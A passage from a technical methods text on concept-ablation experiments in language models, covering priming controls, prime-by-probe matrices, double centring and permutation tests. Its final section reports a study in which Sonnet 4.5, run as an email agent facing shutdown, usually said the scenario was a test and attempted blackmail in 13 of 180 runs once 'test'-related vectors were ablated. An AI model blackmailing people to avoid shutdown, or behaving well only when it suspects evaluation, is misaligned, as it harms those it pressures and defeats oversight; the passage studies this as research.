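The design assumes the concept is present in one condition and nearly absent in the other, which experimenters can measure before removing anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the most detailed evidence. Claude models had to copy a sentence such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an unrelated instruction. Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the target word, such as the name of a fruit, ever ranked first in the J-lens readout as the model wrote.

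The target almost never appeared without an instruction. When the prompt included an instruction to think about the concept, the target appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, and generally more often in larger models. When the prompt described the concept as irrelevant to the task, the target appeared much less often, but still more often than without an instruction.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested prompts that mentioned the concept without any instruction. For categories such as fruits and for arithmetic problems, a bare mention put the target in first place on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only modestly. Telling the model not to think about the concept produced about the same rate as a bare mention. Only describing the concept as irrelevant brought the rate well below that level. Because one appearance at any layer and token position counted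 as a success, the measure may miss differences in how strongly or how long the model represented the concept. Still, an unprimed condition for these models should avoid the word altogether, since even an instruction such as "don't think about dogs" primes the concept.

The same kind of instruction had a much weaker effect on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in a replication of earlier Anthropic work. The replication used 50 concepts and 50 sentences and added a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the concept. Telling the model to think about a concept reliably increased the activations' cosine similarity with the concept's direction, but the increase was small compared with the variation among unrelated concepts. Telling it not to think about the concept gave nearly the same result as not mentioning the concept. Sparse autoencoder features separated the conditions more clearly,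 so the increase may be small partly because cosine similarity is a crude measure.

The replication also shows how priming can interfere with the test. In 712 of the 2,500 trials where the model was told to think about the concept, it failed to copy the sentence exactly, usually because it worked the concept into the text. Excluding those trials keeps the text identical across conditions, but probably also removes many in which the prime had the strongest effect.

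A prime may strengthen one representation of a concept and leave another unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The J-lens score for "python" rose, but the reading of a linear classifier for Python code, with its main J-lens components removed, hardly changed, although real Python code did change it. Across four properties, including tense and part of speech, real examples moved the classifier by three to six standard deviations, while instructions moved it by about one at most. A real past-tense sentence strongly activated the tense classifier but left "past" far down the J-lens ranking. If an experimenter plans to remove a J-lens vector, the prime has to raise that vector's reading, and a passage that is obviously about the concept may not do so.

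Ding (2026) set a check of this kind in advance for *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, a study of how a model's reading of one sentence affects the next. Ding added context sentences intended to make the model expect an object after certain verbs, such as "the deer" after "hunted". The check required this expectation to rise in more than 70% of the item sets. It rose on average in every model, but in only 48% to 64% of the sets, so Ding treated the planned test as uninformative. If a prime failed, a null result from an ablation would be uninformative for the same reason.

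Whether a concept is present before the edit also helps explain why some edits fail. Gurnee and colleagues tested 192 swaps in prompts built from sixteen questions about countries, months, animals or number words. For example, they exchanged the J-lens vectors for France and China in "the capital of France is". A swap succeeded if the model's top choice became the answer that fitted the new concept.

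| Concepts | Successful swaps at normal strength |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

Edits succeeded more often for months than for animals, where they rarely worked. Doubling the edit strength raised the total number of successes to 101. Success varied with how strongly the original concept was present, measured by the cosine similarity between its J-lens vector and the unedited activations. Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest. However, these categories also differ in other ways, and each had only four arguments, so the result can't show that presence alone caused the difference. The J-lens vectors for number words might also not match the directions the model uses to represent numbers.

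Because the success rate for animals is low, an ablation of "dog" may be hard to interpret. If the J-lens vector is only weakly present even when the text names the animal, removing it may have little effect in either condition. The difference of differences would then be close to zero, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the model doesn't depend on the concept or represents most of it outside that vector.

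### Keeping the text and changing the task

A concept can be present without the model using it. In the passage-language experiment described earlier, the language's name was about equally readable in all four tasks. Swapping the name changed which author the model named but not the language in which it continued the passage.

This design can avoid the difference in dose. Since the same text makes the concept similarly available in every task, an edit should change the activations by a similar amount whether or not the task needs the concept. Any damage caused by the edit's size should therefore appear in the continuation task too. However, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts rather than ablating them and used only eight passages, and fluent continuation may be harder to disrupt than naming an author. A version using ablation would need tasks of similar difficulty and would have to measure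 directly how much the edit removes in each.

The task can change what the model represents even when the text is identical. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right place, but numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-lens readout. Numbers appeared when it had to report the width, and more often still when it had to give the first letter of the number. In one passage, swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed the reported width from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but didn't move the line breaks. An ablation of number vectors would remove very little in the continuation task, so experimenters can't assume that it removes the same amount whenever the passage is the same.

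One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues used ablation after a prime, which was a sentence that implied a concept without naming it. For example, one sentence implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. The researchers then asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They removed the implied concept's J-lens vector from an early or a late band of layers and measured the probability that the model would name that concept.

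| Layers ablated | Asked to name the concept | Asked to name something else |
|---|---|---|
| Early (38–54% of the way through) | Little change | Names the concept about five times as often |
| Late (75–92%) | Names it less often | Names it even less often than before |

Ablating the vector in late layers made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction, which fits word suppression. Ablating it in early layers had little effect on naming but made the model much worse at avoiding the concept. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model uses the early representation to hold back the concept when necessary. An experimenter who tested only naming would have concluded that the model didn't need the vector in early layers.

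The analysis included only 63 items, on which the intact model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it. Chance may have contributed to these extreme scores, which makes some decline likely. To control for this, the researchers also weakened another concept from the same category by an equal amount. This only slightly increased failures to avoid the implied concept, so neither the selection nor the size of the edit explains most of the effect.

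This is the closest published ablation to the design in this section, with the same prime, two tasks, a same-category control and a matched dose. But it had no unprimed condition, so the results show which task depends on the vector after the prime, but not how much harm the ablation does when nothing suggests France.

### Primed injection trials

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) compared primed and unprimed conditions when injecting concepts rather than ablating them. They told two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that an experimenter could inject thoughts into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In the unprimed condition, the model's earlier reply was "Ok." In the primed condition, the researchers replaced that reply with the concept they were injecting, such as "Bread."

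Neither model claimed to detect a thought when the researchers injected nothing, with or without the prime. When they injected a concept, priming raised the models' rate of naming it correctly more than their rate of detecting a thought. This held at every layer tested. The table shows the largest improvement for each measure, along with the changes in log-odds.

| Model and injection layer | Measure | Unprimed | Primed | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
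|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | Detection | 22.7% | 34.1% | 11.4 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, layer 35 | Identification | 6.1% | 23.8% | 17.7 | 1.57 |
| Llama, layer 40 | Detection | 28.7% | 36.5% | 7.8 | 0.36 |
| Llama, layer 40 | Identification | 8.1% | 17.4% | 9.3 | 0.87 |

In Llama, the gains look similar in points, but the gain in identification is more than twice as large in log-odds. The conclusion that priming helps identification more doesn't depend on the scale in these cases.

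Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that the models detect an anomaly through one process and identify its content through another. The second process could be copying. A model that detects an anomaly could use the word "Bread." in its earlier reply to guess that the injected concept was bread. To test this, a researcher could write "Trumpet." in the reply while injecting "bread". If the model then reported trumpets, the written word would be determining its answer, and an improvement from a matching prime would be weak evidence of how well the model identifies the injected concept.

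### Ruling out other effects of the prime

A prime about dogs makes the model represent "dog", but it may also supply a word for the model to copy, provide another way to reach the answer, lengthen the prompt or activate the model's representation of animals in general. Any of these other effects can change the difference of differences.

Copying earlier answers from the prompt can account for most of a priming effect. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) asked 15 models to classify nouns as living or nonliving, presenting each noun four times with other trials in between. In the seven base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the correct answer's margin rose by 5.0 to 6.9 between the first and fourth presentations. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with dots but kept the repeated nouns, the gain averaged 0.70, about 15% of the full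 effect. Changing the labels between presentations also reduced the effect.

In the same test, seven of eight instruction-tuned models did worse on repeated words than on new ones. Priming can therefore lower the intact model's performance, so the primed condition may not have the higher baseline.

The simplest way to prevent copying is to imply the concept without naming it or giving the answer, as "barks at the postman" does. If the prime has to contain the word, the control should contain it too. Ding did this when testing whether a corrected statement still influences a model. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", eight of nine models still gave some preference to Thursday. The control replaced the first sentence with "The dinner is on Thursday", so Thursday appeared equally often but not as a claim about the meeting. For the pet question, the control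 could mention that Ben's neighbour has a dog. Alternatively, the prime could ask the model to think about dogs and the control could tell it that dogs are irrelevant, but the experimenter must check that the second instruction weakens the representation.

Even when the prime doesn't contain the answer, it may let the model reach the answer without using the concept. "Barks" often occurs near "puppies", so a model could answer by association without first representing a dog. Removing "dog" would then leave the answer unchanged, and the experimenter would underestimate how much the model uses the concept in other contexts. Using primes with different clues helps, because the same association is less likely to work for all of them. The removed vector might also contain some of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this in two-step questions by swapping either the intermediate concept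 or the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model works out "spider" before "8".

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The target is "forest", and the distractor is "hospital", which fits the usual meaning. A neutral-word control removes the familiar association but keeps the same two possible answers. It replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class".

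The score is log P(target) − log P(distractor). In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, it was 8.03 with "doctor" and averaged 16.64 over six neutral words, so the familiar meaning reduced the target's advantage by 8.61. Across the 11 models Wang tested, the average reduction ranged from 1.31 to 2.71. Both conditions use the same two answers, so a general preference for one of them cancels out. An ablation study could score "puppies" against "kittens" after "Ben's pet is a dog" and after the same sentence with a neutral word in place of "dog", each with and without the ablation.

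Wang also shows why the two answers should be scored separately. In five small models, Wang tested items that define a word as its opposite. Copying activations from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three word positions restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin. When the activation at the target word in the definition came from a different item, recovery was lower in every case tested. The distractor's score still fell, but the target's score fell much more than it did with the matching activation. Likewise, an ablation could shrink the margin between "puppies" and "kittens" by lowering the score for "puppies" or by raising the score for "kittens".

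Added text can affect the results even if it is unrelated to the concept. In Ren and Wang's classification task, most instruction-tuned models gained less from repetition when more trials separated the presentations, while base models showed no such decline. An ablation at every position also edits more activations when the prime is long. The unprimed condition should therefore contain a neutral passage that matches the prime in length, format and distance from the probe question. Editing only the tokens of the probe question would hold the number of edits constant, but the model could still retrieve the concept from unedited tokens in the prime.

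Punctuation and style can even reverse the result. Ding used sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", in which "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted" but turns out to be the subject of "ran". Ding wanted to know whether the abandoned reading makes a model more likely to treat a noun as an object in the next sentence. A comma after "hunted" prevents the misreading, but also changes the punctuation. Replacing "hunted" with "slept" prevents it too, but changes the verb. Ding combined the changes:

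effect = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

Effects of the comma alone or the verb alone cancel out. Across 22 models, the remaining effect averaged 0.72 in log-odds. When models wrote their own continuations, simply comparing the sentences with and without the comma gave the opposite result in seven of eight Llama and Qwen models. Those models had copied the prime's style and left out commas too.

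Ding then edited a direction inside this design, which comes close to combining priming with ablation. At the words "the deer", Ding took a direction that separates objects from subjects and set the activations' value along it to the average for subjects. This left between 50% and 92% of the priming effect in seven models. Shifts of equal size along random directions left 42% to 83%, and the chosen direction removed more than the random ones in only three of the seven models, so the loss alone does not show that the direction carried part of the abandoned reading. The four primes controlled for the influence of the comma and the verb, but not for the effect of disturbing the activations.

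A prime about dogs may also activate cats and animals in general, just as Sonnet 4.5's J-lens readout included "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the model read only the word "shark". A larger drop after the dog prime could therefore come from losing what the animals share. A neutral passage can't reveal this, so the experimenter also removes "dog" after a passage about a pet that purrs, where the target answer is "kittens".

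Suppose removing "dog" lowers accuracy by 40 points after the dog prime, 35 after the cat prime and 5 after the neutral passage. The drop after the dog prime is 35 points larger than after the neutral passage but only 5 points larger than after the cat prime, so most of the harm would come from losing something that dogs and cats share. If the drop after the cat prime were 8 points instead, most of the harm after the dog prime would be specific to dogs. One cat prime can't show whether removing "dog" would affect "horse" or "wolf" more, which is the reason for crossing many primes with many probe questions.

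## The full prime-by-probe matrix

An experimenter who crosses primes with probe questions can also vary which direction to remove.

### Three factors

The full design independently varies which concept is primed, which direction is removed and which concept is probed. Each cell gives the drop in accuracy relative to the intact model with the same prime and probe questions. Each pair of prime and probe needs its own baseline because a passage about dogs may change how well even the intact model answers questions about France.

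Four concepts give 64 ablated conditions (4 primes × 4 removed directions × 4 probes) and 16 baselines. The usual prime-by-probe matrix includes only the 16 ablated conditions in which the removed direction is that of the primed concept, so each row stands for both a prime and a removed direction.

In a full matrix, the intact model must be able to answer every probe question after every prime. The question about Ben's pet is unsuitable, because after a passage about France the model would often give another answer, and ablation could not lower its accuracy much. The model can answer a question such as "The young of the animal that barks is a" after any passage, but that question activates "dog" by itself, so the prime makes less difference than it did in the four-cell design.

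Suppose that removing "dog" after a passage about a dog lowers accuracy on dog questions by 40 points. The usual matrix changes the prime and the direction together, so it can't show which of them matters. Three extra conditions would help:

| Prime | Direction removed | Probe | What a drop of nearly 40 would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Dog | Dog | The questions depend on the dog direction whatever the passage is about |
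| Dog | Cat | Dog | The questions depend on something that both directions contain, or the passage makes the model easy to disrupt |
| Dog | Random, dose-matched | Dog | After this passage, any edit of the same size does the harm |

The usual matrix also measures harm to "cat" only after a passage about dogs. Removing "dog" after a passage about a cat would measure the harm while the model is using "cat". The harm might be smaller there, since the activations would contain less of the dog direction. Adding a neutral passage and a matched random direction to the four-concept design brings the total to 120 conditions, including baselines.

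### Splitting the diagonal into three parts

The following invented matrix shows drops in percentage points for two animals and two countries.

| Concept primed and removed | Dog questions | Cat questions | France questions | Japan questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat | 15 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Japan | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

The eight cells that pair an animal with a country all show a drop of 5, which estimates general damage. The four same-category cells off the diagonal average 12.5, so belonging to the same category adds 7.5. The diagonal averages 35, which is 22.5 more than the same-category cells:

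35 = 5 (general) + 7.5 (category) + 22.5 (concept-specific)

Attributing all 35 points to the loss of the concept would overstate the specific effect by more than half. The average also combines two different splits, 5 + 10 + 25 for animals and 5 + 5 + 20 for countries. Overlapping directions could explain the larger category effect for animals.

"General" here means only that the harm extends to all four concepts. If "dog" and "France" shared something that "seven" and "purple" lacked, losing it would count as general damage in this table. A wider choice of concepts makes the estimate more reliable.

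The split assumes the three kinds of harm add up, but a model can fail a question only once. Suppose instead that the intact model answers everything correctly and each kind of harm removes a fixed share of the correct answers left by the others. General damage leaves 95%, the category loss leaves 92.1% of those, and the concept loss leaves 74.3% of what remains, giving the same final accuracy of 65%. Under this assumption, losing the concept alone would lower accuracy by 25.7 points instead of 22.5. The difference is larger when the general damage is severe.

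The matrix improves on the four-cell design in that every cell in a row has the same prime, edited in the same way. The edits no longer match exactly if the experimenter also edits the question's tokens, because a dog question contains more of the dog direction than a Japan question does. Editing only the passage avoids this problem but lets the model rebuild "dog" from the question.

Some studies condense a table like this into one number. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, ablated the autoencoder features most relevant to one class of text and measured the accuracy of linear classifiers for every class. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which uses the same test, compares the mean change on the diagonal with the mean change everywhere else. For the invented matrix, the difference is 35 − 7.5 = 27.5 points. This score mixes concept-specific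 and category effects, and the mix depends on which concepts are chosen. If the matrix had many more categories of two concepts each, nearly all the off-diagonal cells would be unrelated pairs and the score would approach 30, even though the ablation would be no more specific. The score is also based on the accuracy of classifiers rather than the model's own answers.

### Destructive rows and fragile columns

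A large number on the diagonal may come from an ablation that damages everything, in which case the whole row will be high. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, provide an example from Gemma 2 2B. They identified groups of autoencoder features for particular concepts, such as China, and relations, such as "capital city". They set these groups to zero and tested the model on three tasks it had answered perfectly before. The table shows the points lost.

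| Source of the ablated features | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Word translation | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Verb transformation | 27 | 36 | 37 |

The diagonal measures collateral damage within a task, because it leaves out questions about the exact combination of concept and relation that the researchers ablated. Ablating verb features lowered scores by 37 points on other verb questions, by nearly as much on translation, and by 27 points on facts about countries. Most of the 37-point drop therefore isn't specific to verbs.

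Directional ablation can be destructive too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested directions associated with 54 artificial language impairments. Removing each direction after every block of the unimpaired model changed its answer in all 54 cases. Removal also undid the impairments, but the paper concludes that this doesn't show the impairments acted through those directions, because removal damaged the unimpaired model too.

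A fragile probe question produces the opposite pattern, with high values down a column. The clearest case comes from image generation, in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025). They chose 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They retrained a text-to-image model to treat the name of one concept as an empty prompt. They then used the retrained model to generate 500 images for each concept, and checked whether an image classifier's top five predictions included that concept.

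After the researchers erased "English springer", a breed of spaniel, the classifier no longer found it in any of the images. Detection of related dog breeds also fell sharply, while detection of most other concepts hardly changed. The exceptions were "Bell Cote", a small rooftop structure that holds bells, and "Oboe". Detection of both fell whichever concept the researchers erased, even "Taylor Swift" or "Van Gogh".

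The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. Its drawings of them were probably only just recognisable, so a small disturbance could make it fail. In version 2.1 of the Stable Diffusion image generator, the fragile concepts were "Bell Cote" and "Projector", which also started from low scores. An experimenter who erased "saxophone" and tested only other instruments would have wrongly concluded that "Oboe" was damaged because it is also an instrument.

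Double centring removes both patterns. From each cell, the experimenter subtracts its row mean and its column mean, then adds back the mean of the whole table:

centred drop = drop − row mean − column mean + overall mean

For verb transformation in the table from Gemma 2 2B, this gives 37 − 33.3 − 12.3 + 13.8, or about 5. For word translation it gives 17 − 5.7 − 20 + 13.8, also about 5. Each ablation therefore harmed its own task by about the same amount beyond what we would expect from its row and column, even though the diagonal entries, 37 and 17, are very different.

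In the four-concept matrix, suppose that removing France lowered scores on every question by an extra 20 points, and that every ablation lowered scores on Japan questions by an extra 15. Removing "dog" would then lower scores by 20 points on Japan questions but only 15 on cat questions, as if dogs had more in common with Japan than with cats. Double centring changes these values to −9.4 and −3.1, the same values it gives for the original matrix.

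The averages in the three-part split are more robust than individual cells. With the extra damage, the estimate of general harm rises from 5 to 13.75, but the category and concept-specific parts stay at 7.5 and 22.5. Every row and every column contains one diagonal cell, one same-category cell and two unrelated ones, so the extra damage raises all three averages equally and cancels when one is subtracted from another. If the categories had different sizes or some cells were missing, it would not generally cancel, and the experimenter would have to estimate row and column effects with a regression.

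Centring hides general damage, even when it is severe. If every drop in the table is 50, every centred value is zero. A large drop on the diagonal also raises the means of its row and column, which pushes other cells in them below zero even if ablation reduced accuracy there. The −9.4 above therefore doesn't mean that removing "dog" improved answers about Japan. Experimenters should publish the original drops and baseline accuracies next to the centred table.

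### Asymmetry between two concepts

Removing "dog" may harm "cat" more than removing "cat" harms "dog". Some of this asymmetry can arise because removing some concepts does more damage to every concept, or because some concepts are more easily damaged. For example, if removing "France" lowered accuracy by an extra 20 points on every concept, it would lower accuracy on dog questions by 25 points, while removing "dog" would lower accuracy on France questions by 5. Double centring removes this difference, which could otherwise be mistaken for a one-way dependence. Only the asymmetry that remains is specific to the pair.

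If removing one concept impairs a second much more than removing the second impairs the first, the model may work out the first concept before the second. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied twelve kinds of fact in two Llama-2 models. For each kind, they set the 3,000 neurons most selective for it to zero and tested the model on held-out examples of all twelve. In both models, disabling the neurons for an athlete's sport strongly reduced accuracy on the athlete's position, but disabling the neurons for position did not have the same effect on sport. The researchers suggest that a model must identify the sport before it can infer the position.

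Most other patterns differed between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models. In the larger model, disabling the neurons for a landmark's country had an unusually strong effect and harmed several other relations that also involve location. Many different ablations affected questions about a person's mother or occupation. Liu and colleagues also measured each drop as a share of the original accuracy, so a loss of 10 points counts twice as much from a baseline of 40% as from one of 80%.

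Accuracy on one relation sometimes improved after the researchers disabled another relation's neurons, especially in the smaller model. Such gains can make an ablation look more selective than it is, because gains on some unrelated subjects can cancel losses on others in the average. Experimenters should therefore also average the absolute size of the changes.

An asymmetry may also depend on how the researchers chose what to remove. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ablated neurons selective for particular languages and measured the harm to other languages. They first ranked neurons by multiplying each activation by its gradient, a measure of how much the output responds to it. When they ranked neurons by the difference in activation between languages, the direction of the asymmetry reversed. A similar check for concept directions is to repeat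 the matrix with directions from a second method, such as differences of means instead of J-lens vectors.

### Permutation tests with repeated concepts

The 16 cells of a four-concept matrix aren't independent, because each concept supplies a whole row and a whole column. A standard test comparing the four diagonal cells with the other twelve assumes independence, so it can make weak evidence look strong.

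A permutation test for a concept-specific effect can keep the rows and columns intact. The null hypothesis is that the directions within a category are interchangeable. If removing "dog" and removing "cat" did the same kind of harm, swapping the labels of those two rows would make no systematic difference. The experimenter calculates the mean diagonal drop minus the mean same-category drop, repeats this for every rearrangement of the row labels within categories, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original.

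For the invented matrix, the true labels give 22.5. Swapping the two animals gives −2.5, swapping the two countries gives 2.5, and swapping both pairs gives −22.5. The true labels rank first, but they would do so by chance one time in four, so the p-value is 0.25 no matter how large the effect is. With three concepts in each of the two categories, there would be 36 arrangements, and the p-value could be as low as 0.03. More wordings of the dog questions would make each cell more precise, but only more concepts would add arrangements.

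Rearranging labels across categories doesn't isolate concept-specific effects, because it also detects effects shared by a whole category. Suppose a matrix has five categories of five concepts, and removing any animal concept harms answers about all five animals equally. Almost every random rearrangement would pair some animal directions with non-animal questions and lower the diagonal, so the test would give a very small p-value even though there is no concept-specific effect.

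The experimenter can test for the category effect itself by shuffling which concepts belong to which category. Each concept's row and column have to move together so that the diagonal stays in place. Two categories of two concepts allow only three groupings. Eight concepts in two equal categories allow 35, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they use injuries to infer how the brain is organised. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes their standard solution, the double dissociation. If one lesion impairs one ability but not another, and a second lesion does the reverse, the two brain areas are probably independent to some degree. The classic example contrasts damage to Broca's area, which impairs speaking, with damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs understanding speech.

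A single dissociation is much weaker evidence because one ability may be more fragile. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) disabled the units of a small speech network one at a time. The ablations caused somewhat more errors on invented words than on real ones, and none showed the opposite pattern. Invented words may be harder to repeat after any damage, which would be a column effect. Disabling one unit raised the error rate to as much as 80% on both kinds of word, the pattern expected of a destructive row.

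Any two concepts in the matrix form a two-by-two block that can show a double dissociation. In the invented example, "dog" and "France" come close to the ideal, since ablating either one lowers scores on its own questions by at least 30 points and on the other's by only 5. "Dog" and "cat" show a partial double dissociation, with drops of 40 points on the ablated concept's questions and 15 on the other's. Adding the two differences gives (40 − 15) + (40 − 15) = 50. This sum stays the same if one ablation does more damage to all questions, or if one concept's questions are easier to disrupt, as long as those effects are additive.

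A double dissociation doesn't show that the model stores the two concepts separately. In the earlier idealised example, the dog and cat directions share an animal component, but they would still produce a double dissociation, because removing either direction reduces its own concept's reading much more than the other's.

Network simulations support the same caution. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage to a network produced crossed deficits without separate modules. Psychologists often treat verbal and spatial memory as separate systems because different distractions disrupt them. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduced such a double dissociation with a model that has no dedicated system for either.

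Choosing the clearest pair after seeing the results can also make concepts look more separate than they are. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to a pathway connecting language areas. One named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words, and another named 28% of pictures but repeated every word. But across the whole group, the two scores correlated at 0.73, so patients who did badly at one task usually did badly at the other. A matrix of twelve concepts contains 66 pairs, and noise alone may make a few of them look like double dissociations.

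### Ablating one task's circuit and testing the others

The most systematic comparison of this kind in language models concerns circuits, the sets of parts that a model relies on for a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, identifying which person in a sentence receives something, and two sets of science questions. Each circuit had two versions, one made up of attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process token positions separately) and one made up of individual neurons within the MLP blocks.

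They set each circuit's activations to zero and tested all six tasks. For each task, the specificity gap is the drop from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five:

gap for task A = drop on A without A's circuit − mean drop on A without another task's circuit

This compares cells within a column, so a fragile task doesn't by itself create a gap. A circuit whose removal damages every task can enlarge the gap for its own task, but it lowers the gaps for the others, and these effects cancel in the average over all six tasks.

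Li and Subramani used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate which parts matter. They repeated the experiment with mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Parts in the circuit | Method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
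| Heads and blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks had passed the random control. Compared with ablating a random set of the same size and composition, ablating a task's circuit removed an additional 56% of the model's original accuracy on average. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. With only the random control, an experimenter would have learned that these parts mattered for addition but not that they also mattered for the other tasks.

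RelP's average gap of 5.4 points also combines gaps of about 13 points in both Gemma models with gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. Even ablating the neuron circuits caused considerable general damage. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on addition, one multiple-choice task and both sets of science questions by 26% to 31% of its original level.

The gap doesn't separate category effects from general damage. For the easier set of science questions, one of the five comparison circuits came from the harder set in the same benchmark, and the neuron circuits for these two tasks overlapped. Including the harder set's circuit probably makes the easier set's circuit look less specific than it would in a comparison with only unrelated tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the intact model scored 51% on Boolean logic questions, which have two possible answers, so its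 score could hardly fall.

### Zero and mean ablation

For a concept direction d, mean ablation replaces the activation's reading with a typical value m instead of zero:

h′ = h − (h·d)d + md

Suppose activations have an average reading of 3 on ordinary text and 5 on text about dogs. Zero ablation sets the reading to 0, which moves the activation by 5 on dog text and by about 3 on everything else. That could harm unrelated answers and raise the whole row. Mean ablation sets the reading to 3 instead, so it moves the activation by 2 on dog text and hardly at all on a typical unrelated passage. If a row shows broad damage under zero ablation but becomes selective under mean ablation, the abnormal reading of 0 probably caused much of that damage.

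The texts used to calculate m also determine what the ablation tests. Averaging over texts about animals leaves the reading at a level typical of animals, which removes less of the category than averaging over all texts. Li and Subramani averaged over altered versions of the tested task's own prompts, so their mean ablation preserved much of what those prompts had in common, such as their format. That may be why the neuron circuits looked somewhat more specific than under zero ablation.

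Their conclusions were otherwise the same for both kinds of ablation. With the main settings, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) also found that different methods agreed, in a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Zeroing certain attention heads, replacing their outputs with averages, and copying in outputs from ordinary addition each made the model return to ordinary sums every time.

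The replacement mattered more in the image experiments. Bui and colleagues found that mapping a concept to an unrelated one damaged other concepts about as much as mapping it to an empty prompt. Among the replacements that still erased the target effectively, a close relative, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", preserved other concepts best. A synonym caused even less damage but left much of the original concept in place.

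### Tables for directions without separate primes

Li and Subramani disabled heads, blocks and neurons in their circuit study, and Bui and colleagues retrained an image generator. Neither study removed a direction from a primed language model. In both, the test prompt itself had to activate whatever the researchers were testing.

Experiments on languages come closer because they use directional ablation. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) removed the directions of the two features most specific to a language, one layer at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the French directions worsened predictions mainly on French text. In some layers it also made predictions on Spanish much worse, but it hardly changed those on Japanese. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features,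 which explains some of the harm to Spanish.

*LangFIR* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with a different way of choosing features. Ablation mainly affected the target language, but removing the English features changed almost nothing in most layers. The paper suggests that English is mixed with general concepts and spread across many features, so the two removed directions may have contained little of it. A row of near-zero effects therefore doesn't show that the model can do without its representation of English.

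These tables vary the direction removed and the language tested, but each text serves as both prime and test. Using a separate prime should be feasible, because Deng and colleagues also placed Spanish text before French and Korean nouns. This raised the Spanish feature's activation on the nouns and lowered the activation of the nouns' own language features. An experiment could vary only the prime by removing the French directions from the same French words after French, Spanish and Japanese passages.

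## How a well-controlled result can still mislead

An ablation can pass every control described so far even if the model hasn't lost the concept. Suppose removing a J-lens vector only stops the model from saying the corresponding word. In a prime-by-probe matrix whose questions ask for the names of animals, removing "dog" would harm only the questions whose answer is "dog", and the same would hold for the other animals. The matrix would have a clean diagonal, and removing random directions of the same size would do little because that wouldn't suppress the answers.

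A model that relies on a concept may still answer correctly after an ablation, because later layers rebuilt the concept or because the ablated direction contained only part of it.

### Losing a word instead of a concept

Word suppression is hardest to rule out when researchers judge an ablation by text that the model writes freely. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 as an assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The intact model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", at every token position.

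| | Intact model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| States that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

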